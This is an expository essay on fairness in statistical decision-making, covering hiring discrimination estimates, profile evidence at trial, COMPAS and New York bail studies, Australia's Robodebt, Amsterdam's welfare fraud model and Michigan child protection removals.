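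| Method | Deserved decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Desert decision method | 0.820 | 0.606 |
| Predict actual decisions from all data | 0.603 | 0.772 |
| Same, but ignore group | 0.766 | 0.628 |
| Same, but allow group no causal effect | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| Reweight the data to correct biased labels | 0.795 | 0.676 |

An employer who judged these methods by how well they matched its past decisions would rank the best one last. However, the best method's advantage over reweighting is small, and the simulation follows the model that the desert decision method assumes.

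They then violated the second assumption by also allowing errors in the opposite direction. The table shows how often a 95 percent confidence interval for θ contained the true value at each level of these errors.

| Errors in the excluded direction | 2,000 people | 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| 5 percent | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| 10 percent | 85.1% | 83.6% |

When the assumption fails, a larger sample makes the interval less reliable because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

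The earlier example shows how a small violation can mislead. Suppose the decision-maker also accepts 5 percent of undeserving disadvantaged people. The disadvantaged group's acceptance rates rise to 0.16 for weak files and 0.325 for strong ones, and the formula now puts the deserved rates at 0.27 and 0.54. The estimate of favoritism toward the advantaged group falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Wrong decisions rise to almost 12 percent of the total, but the estimate of θ falls to under 9 percent because the new errors narrow the gap between the groups.

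Such errors are hard to rule out because they can occur without any preference for the disadvantaged group. An interviewer may just overrate someone. Every imperfect procedure makes random mistakes in both directions, so the second assumption is believable only if Y* already includes those mistakes. Y* is then the decision an unbiased but fallible employer would have made, rather than the one the person's ability entitles her to.

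Other methods are also sensitive to measurement error. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) examined 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research and found that even slight measurement bias could make a fairness check meaningless. Comparisons of predictive values were more sensitive to biased outcomes than comparisons of error rates, so faulty labels are no reason to prefer sufficiency to separation. For the COMPAS reoffending score, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calculated how much reoffending by white defendants would have to go unrecorded to explain the differences between white and Black defendants. The amount depends on the measure of fairness, so no single correction would remove all the differences.

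### The résumé experiment

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a Black-sounding or White-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points.

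Zhang and colleagues used the experimenters' classification of résumés as high or low quality for Z. They estimated θ at 1.61 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.85 to 2.36 percent. Nearly all the estimates of favoritism toward White applicants were close to zero. The estimates of discrimination were also near zero for many applicants, but they clustered around 60 percent for a group of 100 to 200, almost all applying to be sales representatives. A model trained to predict employers' actual decisions would reject 65 percent of the Black-named résumés that the desert decision rule would call back.

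The unfairness of 1.61 percent is small partly because most résumés got no callback, whatever the name. If favoritism was close to zero, the callback rate for White names is the deserved rate, and employers turned away about a third of the deserving applicants with Black names.

However, the estimate of θ adds almost nothing to the original result. Random assignment ensures that the two sets of résumés deserve callbacks equally often, apart from chance. If every error favors White-named applicants, the gap in callbacks is the share of Black-named applicants wrongly rejected plus the share of White-named applicants wrongly called back. Because each set is half the sample, θ must be half the gap, or 1.60 percent, and calculating it requires no information about résumé quality.

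The third assumption is needed to separate discrimination from favoritism, and it is doubtful here. Zhang and colleagues argue that employers never saw the quality label, so it could not have affected their bias once the other features are fixed. But then the label can predict what an applicant deserves only if it stands for something else on the résumé, such as an email address, which 92 percent of the high-quality résumés had and only 3 percent of the low-quality ones. Employers could see the address, and they may have given it less weight when the applicant had a Black-sounding name.

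The callback rates give some reason to suspect this. Higher quality raised callbacks from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for White names (a 27 percent increase), but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black names (an 8 percent increase). In the simple model without W, the proportional increase should be at least as large for Black names, because discrimination leaves the ratio between the rates unchanged while favoritism brings the White rates closer together. With these four rates, the formula gives a probability of favoritism of about −19 percent, which is impossible. This is only a rough check, since the full method compares similar résumés and the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also report that mild or moderate violations changed their results little. Still, the experiment provides much better evidence that employers discriminated than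 about which applicants deserved a callback.

### A deserving person with a weak file

Even with a perfect estimate of the deserved rates, the desert decision rule would give the same score to deserving and undeserving people with the same file. Each person's score is P(Y* = 1 | V), the share of people with the same file who deserve acceptance. In the example, everyone with a weak file scores 0.2, including the one in five who deserve acceptance. Suppose each group has 100 people, 80 disadvantaged and 20 advantaged people have weak files, and the employer accepts only people with strong files.

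| | Disadvantaged | Advantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving people with weak files | 16 | 4 |
| Deserving people with strong files | 10 | 40 |
| Share of deserving people accepted | 38% | 91% |

Zhang and colleagues say that their rule is fair by construction and avoids the usual conflict between fairness and accuracy. The rule ignores group and, as they prove, is calibrated for deserved decisions. But calibration does not give deserving people equal chances, as the employer's noisy test showed. The rule corrects how an employer responds to a file, but it does not make the file reflect merit more accurately.

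The first assumption makes this problem harder to detect, because it implies that equal files are equally good evidence in both groups. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of an employer who judges job stability by days worked in the past three years. That figure understates the stability of women who took maternity leave, so a woman may deserve more than a man with the same record. Zhang and colleagues let the decision-maker specify such a difference in advance, but it cannot be inferred from the decisions alone. The acceptance rates in the example fit deserved rates of 20 and 50 percent for everyone. They fit equally well with deserved rates of 22 and 55 percent for disadvantaged people and 12 and 45 percent for advantaged people, which imply more discrimination and more favoritism than the first explanation does. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from outside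 the file, such as how people from each group perform after being hired.

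## What follows for trials, bail and sentencing?

At a criminal trial, merit is innocence of the crime charged. A court could guess it more accurately by using facts about people who resemble the defendant, but American courts often exclude such evidence from trials. Bail judges rely on it every day, because they have to estimate what a defendant will do if released, and most of the available evidence is about similar people.

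### Profile evidence against innocent defendants

In 1992, police in Minneapolis monitored the delivery of a package of raw opium to an apartment that two brothers, Neng and Lee Vue, were renting. At their trial, an expert witness testified that 95 percent of opium smuggling cases in the area involved people of Hmong ancestry. The Vues were Hmong, as were about 6 percent of the local population. The jury convicted them, but an appeals court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had invited the jury to count their ancestry against them.

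Di Bello and O’Neil (2020), in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, use "profile evidence" for any reliable link of this sort between a characteristic and a type of crime. Their other examples include a previous burglary conviction, which by one estimate makes a person 125 times as likely as the general population to commit burglary. They assume that jurors give such evidence exactly the weight it deserves, and argue that it still wrongs innocent defendants:

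1. Lawmakers who write the rules of evidence do not know who will stand trial, but they do know that some innocent defendants will fit a profile and others will not.
2. If the rules admit profiles, prosecutors will use them against the defendants who fit.
3. Rational jurors convict more readily when the evidence of guilt is stronger.
4. Innocent people who fit a profile therefore run a higher risk of conviction than other innocent people facing the same charge.

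Di Bello and O'Neil think innocent defendants have a right not to bear such extra risk, and they support this with a different example. People without a college degree reoffend more often than graduates, so acquitting a guilty person without a degree does society more harm. Suppose a state therefore gave graduates twelve jurors and everyone else six. An innocent defendant without a degree would have a complaint, even if the state cared equally about everyone's interests and was responding only to the difference in harm. That seems right, and a profile raises her risk of being convicted in much the same way as a smaller jury would.

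The principle also counts against profiles that help defendants. If a graduate may tell the jury that graduates commit few crimes, an innocent defendant without a degree faces a higher risk of being wrongly convicted than she does. Di Bello and O'Neil accept that this is unfair but suggest that courts should perhaps allow such evidence anyway, because the graduate also has a right to adequate protection from wrongful conviction.

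### The burglar's shoe size

Ordinary evidence also exposes some innocent people to more risk than others. Di Bello and colleagues imagine that investigators find size 10 footprints in a burglarized apartment. Among innocent people, only those who wear size 10 are at risk from this evidence, but using it does not seem unfair.

Di Bello and O'Neil have an answer, because they assess risks before any particular crime takes place. The next burglar may wear size 8 shoes, so footprint evidence could count against anyone, as could evidence from eyewitnesses, DNA and motives. But only people with a burglary conviction are exposed to evidence of past burglaries, and they are exposed to it at every burglary trial they face.

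Evidence that could incriminate anybody may still incriminate some innocent people more often than others. Di Bello and O'Neil cite a review that found white eyewitnesses were 56 percent more likely than Black eyewitnesses to misidentify an innocent Black suspect. They argue that jurors should give less weight to less reliable testimony, and that this offsets the extra risk.

Discounting weak testimony is sensible, but it equalizes the risk of wrongful conviction only by chance. Suppose witnesses in two neighborhoods identify a guilty suspect 80 percent of the time, but identify an innocent one 2 percent of the time in the first neighborhood and 4 percent in the second. An identification should then multiply the odds of guilt by 40 in the first and by 20 in the second. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 2, the probability of guilt rises to 95 percent in the first neighborhood and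 91 percent in the second. Jurors who convict at 90 percent will convict in both cases, so innocent suspects in the second neighborhood still run twice the risk. Jurors who insist on 93 percent will convict only in the first neighborhood, so only innocent suspects there risk wrongful conviction.

### Evidence that predicts a crime and evidence that a crime produces

Profiles also differ from footprints in that they predate the crime. In an example from Di Bello and colleagues, a man is on trial for sexual battery. The victim has testified, but there is no physical evidence, and the prosecution wants to introduce evidence that the defendant grew up in a violent household and was abused. Those facts are predictive evidence, since they may have helped to cause the crime. Footprints, fingerprints and the victim's memory are diagnostic evidence, which the crime normally produces.

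The distinction between diagnostic and predictive evidence matters because diagnostic evidence tends to depend on what the defendant did. If he is innocent, any fingerprints at the scene are probably someone else's, whereas his childhood was the same whether he is guilty or not. However, a ban on predictive evidence would exclude motives, which courts admit and often need to understand what happened. Di Bello and colleagues therefore combine the distinction with a concern for fair risks in their principle of causal equal protection. That principle makes it unfair to use a violent childhood as evidence of guilt if poverty or race makes such a childhood more likely.

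### Is a profile evidence of this particular crime?

The legal scholar Mike Redmayne defended profile evidence, arguing that a prior conviction can be stronger evidence than an eyewitness. He also suspected that any reason to exclude such evidence would equally exclude evidence of motive, since both rely on generalizations about what people in a certain position tend to do. Di Bello and O'Neil respond that anyone can acquire a motive for some crime. But Redmayne's comparison still holds to some extent, because lawmakers can predict that people with large debts or violent acquaintances will have motives more often than others.

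Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, reject a premise that Redmayne shares with many of his opponents, that profiles are evidence of guilt at all. They begin with the calculation that seems to prove this premise. If prior offenders commit 80 percent of the burglaries in an area and make up 1 percent of its population, learning that a suspect is a prior offender multiplies the odds of guilt by about 0.80 / 0.01 = 80. If a footprint match alone would make him 50 percent likely to be guilty, his record raises the probability to 99 percent. With the figures from the Vue trial, the factor is about 16, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 94 percent.

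According to Di Bello and colleagues, such figures support only the generic hypothesis that the suspect has committed or will commit some burglary. A trial concerns the specific hypothesis that he committed this one. Burglaries also differ, which they illustrate with four equally common kinds.

| Kind of burglary | Share committed by prior offenders | Factor for the odds of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 |
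| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Low-income area, daytime | 90% | 90 |
| Low-income area, night | 95% | 95 |
| All burglaries | 74% | 74 |

If the burglary took place in a wealthy area during the day, the correct factor is 40, not 74. Courts seldom have figures for the relevant kind of crime, so Di Bello and colleagues conclude that the factor is unknown and the profile is not evidence of the specific crime. They compare the profile to an identification by a witness when nobody knows how far away she stood or how good the light was.

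Their illustration supports a weaker conclusion. A factor of 40 still raises a probability of 50 percent to 98 percent. In the illustration, prior offenders make up 1 percent of the population but commit at least 40 percent of every kind of burglary. The record would be irrelevant only if they committed 1 percent of the kind in question. A court that does not know which kind of burglary it faces should be unsure of the factor, but it has no reason to treat the factor as 1.

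The calculation has a more practical flaw: it compares the suspect with the general population. Police often start with people they already know, so many innocent burglary defendants will also have records. If 80 percent of guilty defendants and 40 percent of innocent ones have a record, a record only doubles the odds of guilt, raising a probability of 50 percent to 67 percent. Profiles are therefore probably evidence of guilt, but often much weaker than population figures suggest. The case for excluding profiles has to rest mainly on fairness to the innocent people who fit them.

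### From profiles to risk scores

Di Bello and colleagues suggest that profiles meet less resistance at bail hearings partly because the question there is generic. The judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit any offense, not whether she committed a particular one.

Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, thinks that trials and risk scores have more in common than this. He starts from a well-known puzzle in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nothing else is known about who took part. Any one prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty. Most scholars would not convict him on that basis, but they would convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95 percent of the time. Holm compares a risk score to the 99 percent figure, because it assigns a person to a group with similar features and gives the share of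 that group with some property. He argues that a decision-maker who allocates a benefit by merit must be justified in believing that this particular person has that merit, and that a score alone cannot justify that belief.

Holm's argument covers only decisions based entirely on a score, and bail judges normally see much more than a score. It also has little force if a defendant's present risk is enough to justify detention, because a good score can justify a belief about risk.

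### The COMPAS dispute

American officials have used COMPAS scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The scores depend on answers to a series of questions, and race is not an input. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. It counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

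| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica pointed out that the score was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, "but in very different ways." Among people who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low score.

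Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same for everyone. Among those with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct. Overall, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data reoffended, and with rates that different, an imperfect score could not have met both sides' standards of fairness.

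Later critics also found fault with the data. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from about 36 to 45 percent. This distorted the predictive values but hardly affected the error rates, which do not depend on the share of reoffenders in the sample. Both sides also treated new arrests as new offenses.

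Philosophers have since proposed other tests, several of which *Algorithmic Fairness* describes. Babic and Johnson King compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and treat a difference as a sign that a decision-maker cares less about one group. In Broward County, the ratio was 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.8 for white defendants. But this ratio also depends on base rates. The court in the earlier example made 0.8 false convictions per false acquittal among men and 2.8 among women, even though its error rates were identical for both. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonable losses for others. COMPAS was right about 64 percent of the Black defendants and 67 percent of the white ones, so on this view its fairness depends largely on whether a better score was feasible.

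Green and Hu objected to the terms of the whole debate. They argued that calling a conflict between two statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory." They are right that neither ProPublica's figures nor Northpointe's could settle whether anyone should lose their freedom because of a prediction. But if courts do detain people on that basis, it matters how often they detain people who would have caused no trouble.

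### Equally risky defendants in New York City

ProPublica could check a score against what people later did. Checking judges' bail decisions in the same way requires knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates this for groups, though not for individuals.

The study started with all 1,458,056 arraignments in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Removing some cases, such as those that ended at arraignment, left 595,186 cases and 268 judges. White defendants went free before trial in 76.7 percent of cases and Black defendants in 69.5 percent. Among cases from the same courtroom and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

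The gap could reflect a difference in risk. Arnold and colleagues say that a defendant has misconduct potential if she would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. They wanted to compare release rates for white and Black defendants with the same potential. For defendants of a given race who have none,

release rate = P(released and no misconduct) / P(no misconduct potential).

Court records are enough to calculate the numerator, but the denominator has to be estimated because it includes detained people. In New York, judges rotate through day and night shifts, and soon after their arrest defendants appear before whichever judge is on duty. Each judge in a given courtroom and period therefore sees much the same mix of defendants, so a single estimate of average risk for each race applies to all of those judges.

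If a judge released every defendant, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the average risk in the whole population. No judge does this, but some come fairly close. For each race, Arnold and colleagues plotted judges' release rates against the misconduct rates among the defendants they released, then used three methods to extend the pattern to a release rate of 100 percent.

| Method of extending the pattern | Estimated risk, white | Estimated risk, Black | Gap among equally risky defendants | Share of the 6.8-point gap |
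|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Local line, fitted mainly to lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points | 62% |

They chose the last method because it is the most flexible and gives the smallest gap. By that estimate, almost two thirds of the difference in release rates remains between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. To close the gap, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants each year, or detain that many more white ones.

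A rough calculation from the unadjusted figures shows where the result comes from. Of all white defendants, 56.3 percent were released and committed no misconduct, and by the last method 65.4 percent had no misconduct potential. Judges therefore released about 86 percent of the white defendants without misconduct potential. For Black defendants, the corresponding figures are 46.4 and 56.4 percent, so judges released about 82 percent. The false positive rates, meaning the shares of defendants without misconduct potential who were kept in jail, are therefore about 14 percent for white defendants and 18 percent for Black defendants. Among defendants with misconduct potential, judges released about 59 percent of the white defendants and 53 percent of the Black defendants. The overall measure is an average of the racial gaps in release rates for these two groups, weighted by how common misconduct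 potential is among all defendants.

Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87 percent of judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants. The gaps were smaller among new judges and lenient ones, and judges with large gaps in earlier cases tended to have large gaps in later cases too.

Comparing defendants with similar charges and criminal histories, as many studies do, would have reduced the estimate from 4.2 to 3.5 points. This comparison omits part of what Arnold and colleagues want to measure, although it looks fairer. If police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who relies heavily on past arrests will detain more harmless Black defendants, even if the judge treats defendants with identical records the same way.

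### Why the gap arises

Arnold and colleagues then fitted a model in which each judge sees a noisy signal of a defendant's risk, much like the employer's test score in Aigner and Cain's work. In this model, the gap results from three influences, not all of which widen it.

Judges appear to have used a stricter standard for Black defendants. Among those whom judges only just decided to release, the estimated misconduct rate was 65.1 percent for white defendants and 57.6 percent for Black defendants. Black defendants also had a higher average risk, which counted against the low-risk individuals among them. But judges' signals were about 30 percent less precise for Black defendants, which raised their release rate. Judges release most people, so a noisy signal pulls their estimate of a defendant's risk toward a group average that is already low enough for release. The employer's noisy test helped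 a group in the same way when the pass mark was low.

A single standard of risk would therefore not have produced equal chances. When Arnold and colleagues simulated judges who released more Black defendants until the standards matched, the model's 4.7-point gap became a 4.2-point gap in the opposite direction. They also simulated quotas that set each judge's release rates by race, which nearly eliminated the gap among defendants with equal potential but left judges with a somewhat stricter standard for Black defendants. They set aside the question of whether such quotas would be legal.

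### How far to trust the estimates

The result depends on how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released everyone, which no data can show directly. Arnold and colleagues tested their method on the misconduct predicted from defendants' records, which they could calculate for everyone, and their extrapolations came close to the true averages. They also calculated that if the risk among white defendants is 34.6 percent, the risk among Black defendants would have to be 51.6 percent for the gap to disappear, about eight percentage points above their highest estimate. Without extrapolating, they used judges who released 90 percent of defendants to put the gap between 4 and 7 points.

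Judges are interchangeable only within a courtroom and period, and the main estimates assume that these settings affect all judges' decisions similarly. When Arnold and colleagues relaxed this assumption, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. Arrests may also overstate misconduct among Black defendants, in which case the true gap is larger. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which are less prone to this problem and were the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

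The method also takes misconduct potential as given. If discrimination in housing or jobs makes some people more likely to miss court, the study counts that as a real difference in risk. The method compares averages, so it cannot identify individuals whom a judge wrongly detained.

### Do algorithms do better than judges?

The same approach works for an algorithm's recommendations. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied it to a machine learning algorithm and a simpler regression, both built with New York City data. Neither used race or ethnicity, but the machine learning algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. According to Arnold and colleagues, this difference accounts for 77 percent of the total racial gap in its recommendations. The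 regression, which they modeled on a widely used risk tool, had a similar gap.

A gap of eight points is larger than the 4.2 points found for judges, but judges are not necessarily the better choice. The size of a gap depends partly on how many people a procedure releases, and a more accurate algorithm might detain fewer harmless people of both races. The result does show that removing race from the data is not enough to give equally risky people equal chances.

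### What the law asks of risk tools

This comparison resembles the American legal rule of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects, whatever its purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement held back Black workers and had little to do with how well anyone did the job. Arnold and colleagues argue that the equivalent test for bail compares defendants with the same misconduct potential. Winning such a case would probably require showing a gap, but a gap might not be enough.

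The disparate impact doctrine comes from statutes, not the Constitution, which forbids only intentional discrimination. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's death penalty despite statistics showing large racial disparities. For state courts, the relevant statute is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. Since 2001, private individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI over effects alone, so enforcement has depended on federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

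Rules about the tools mostly concern how judges use them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score at sentencing but not to let it decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. This limit makes sense if a sentence should fit the crime, since two equally guilty people may have very different scores. The court also required a written warning that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as higher risk too often. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule of evidence that would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert testimony. But the federal rules of evidence do not govern bail or sentencing hearings, where judges use risk scores most.

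Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. Di Bello and colleagues draw a similar line between profiles and case-specific evidence. The 2026 Kentucky ruling on facial recognition similarly required police to corroborate a match before an arrest.

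None of these rules requires anyone to report how often a tool misjudges innocent or low-risk people. California comes closer by requiring its pretrial agencies to test their risk tools at least every three years for accuracy and for disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. But the law's definition of such a test does not specify a measure, so an agency could presumably report that equal scores mean equal risk, as Northpointe did, and leave out the error rates. To report those rates, an agency would also have to estimate how the people whom judges detained would have behaved if released. The New York study shows that this is possible where judges take cases in rotation, but a small county with one or two judges would have too little variation between judges to use the same method.

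## What follows for welfare and child protection?

Most people who claim benefits are entitled to them, so a fairly accurate fraud check can still accuse more honest people than cheats. If 1 percent of 100,000 recipients commit fraud, a system that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest recipients will flag 800 cheats and 4,950 honest people.

| | Cheats | Honest recipients | All recipients |
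|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 14 percent of the flagged people are cheats. For cheats to make up half of those flagged, the system could flag no more than 0.8 percent of honest recipients. The 1 percent fraud rate is only an illustration, but fraud seems to be rare. According to a summary by DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, a public inquiry heard evidence that fraud in the country's welfare system was tiny.

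An honest recipient's risk of a false accusation is 5 percent, lower than the innocent defendant's 10 percent in the earlier example. But police and prosecutors choose whom to bring before a court, while a benefit office can run a computer check on everybody. The harm depends on what happens after the flag. The 4,950 honest people who are flagged lose little if an official phones the employer and closes the file, but if the office sends them a bill, they lose money unless they can show that it is wrong.

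### How Robodebt misread people's earnings

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people bills based on a calculation that was often wrong. Benefits there depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took income figures from the tax office, averaged them over a longer period such as a year, and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported each fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), if the average exceeded a person's reported income, the welfare agency inferred that she had under-reported, invited her to rebut the inference, and demanded repayment if she failed to.

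The table shows two people who both claimed benefits in the second half of the year and reported no earnings while doing so.

| | Earned per fortnight, first half | Earned per fortnight, second half | Income for the year | Average per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked half the year | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 | A$1,000 |
| Worked all year | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 | A$1,000 |

The first person told the truth, and the second hid A$13,000. Their merit differed, but the evidence against them was identical, so the scheme accused both of hiding A$1,000 a fortnight.

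The risk of a false accusation varied among honest people. Someone with steady wages faced little risk, because her average matched her actual pay. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that stable earnings are unlikely among people who don't work standard full-time hours, particularly students, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People who move in and out of work are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it was applied to.

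The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court's earlier ruling, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), declared such debts invalid where the government had relied only on averaging annual income and had no other evidence that the person's income was likely to have been constant. That qualification makes sense because an annual figure is good evidence about somebody whose pay is known to be steady.

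The government had no valid case against the 433,000 people, but they had not necessarily all received the right amount. When officials recalculated some debts from better information, part of the group turned out to owe at least as much as the government had taken from them.

The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. In 2020 it also agreed to settle a class action, and the court approved the A$112 million settlement in 2021. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, after a Royal Commission (a public inquiry) had uncovered new evidence about what officials knew. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. People from whom the government recovered more than they owed can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others whose debts began with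 averaging can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them financial loss or an injury such as a psychiatric illness. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment instead. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individual ones to begin in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive anything, so compensation depends partly on whether people managed to deal with the paperwork.

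### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Unlike Robodebt's designers, who ignored an obvious source of error, officials in Amsterdam tried hard to avoid errors when they built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. They gave Lighthouse Reports the model's code and documents for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and ran analyses for its journalists on data that privacy law kept the city from sharing.

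The model used 15 facts about each applicant, not including gender, nationality or ethnic background, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a category that covers mistakes as well as fraud. The city took this label from its own past investigations and admitted that the labeling left room for subjective judgment. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with foreigners' applications, the model could have learned to do the same.

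Lighthouse Reports compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

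Flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications were far more likely to be flagged. The last row shows this false positive rate, which separation requires to be equal for both groups.

The city chose to equalize the third row instead. It reasoned that wrongful investigations harm people and that each group should bear an equal share of that harm. But the third row gives a share of all applicants, including those who needed investigation and so could not be wrongly flagged. The figures imply that 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and only 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had set the third row at 14 percent for both groups, the risk of being wrongly flagged among applicants who needed no investigation would still have been 26 percent for the Dutch and 35 percent for the non-Dutch.

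To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the past cases used to train the model. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Before the change, applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones. Afterward, the difference nearly vanished on the city's measure. Other disparities grew, as one would expect from the theorems about conflicting criteria. The gap widened between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and between full-time parents and other applicants in false positive rates.

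From June to August 2023 the city used the new model on all incoming applications. The earlier bias had reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely than men. The city had wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. Instead, it mostly ended up with more investigations and found problems in about the same share as before. It shelved the project in November 2023.

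Part of the failure probably came from a cutoff that was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. Raising the cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and it suggests that equal error rates on past cases are weak evidence about how a model will treat new applicants.

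Going back to caseworkers did not eliminate bias either. In the city's data, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, though they seemed to treat non-Dutch applicants slightly better than Dutch ones. All these comparisons rely on the city's own calculations, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

Rotterdam was much less careful. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Rotterdam's model, which the city no longer uses, raised the risk scores of people who spoke little Dutch, and according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), seeming shy to a social worker raised them further. An honest immigrant could do little about either. In *Motherhood in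 the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write that the model disproportionately affected migrant mothers in deprived areas, and argue that the city could have spotted the problem beforehand by examining the categories it put into the model.

### Children at equal risk

Wrongly flagging an honest claimant helps nobody, but removing a child from home may protect the child while harming the parents. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) studies how Michigan's child protection agency makes removal decisions for Black and white children.

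A case begins when somebody, often a teacher or police officer, calls a hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. A screener decides whether the agency should investigate. If so, an investigator visits the family and may recommend foster care. The phone system sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices mostly assign investigators in rotation, so the researchers could use the same approach as the New York bail study. They analyzed 206,570 calls handled by 162 screeners and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators.

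The decision should depend on whether the child would suffer further maltreatment at home. The researchers counted a child as at risk if leaving her at home would lead to another investigation within six months. They could observe this directly for nearly every child, because only 2 percent of calls ended in foster care. Missing outcomes are therefore a much smaller problem here than in bail decisions, where judges detain a large share of defendants.

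The estimated risk was slightly higher for white children (14.1 percent of calls) than for Black children (12.9 percent), but the agency was more likely to act when the child was Black. The table compares children with the same risk.

| Decision | Extra chance for a Black child | Relative to the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Screener orders an investigation | 5.0 points | 8% |
| Investigator places the child in foster care | 1.7 points | 50% |
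| Call ends in foster care | 1.1 points | 55% |

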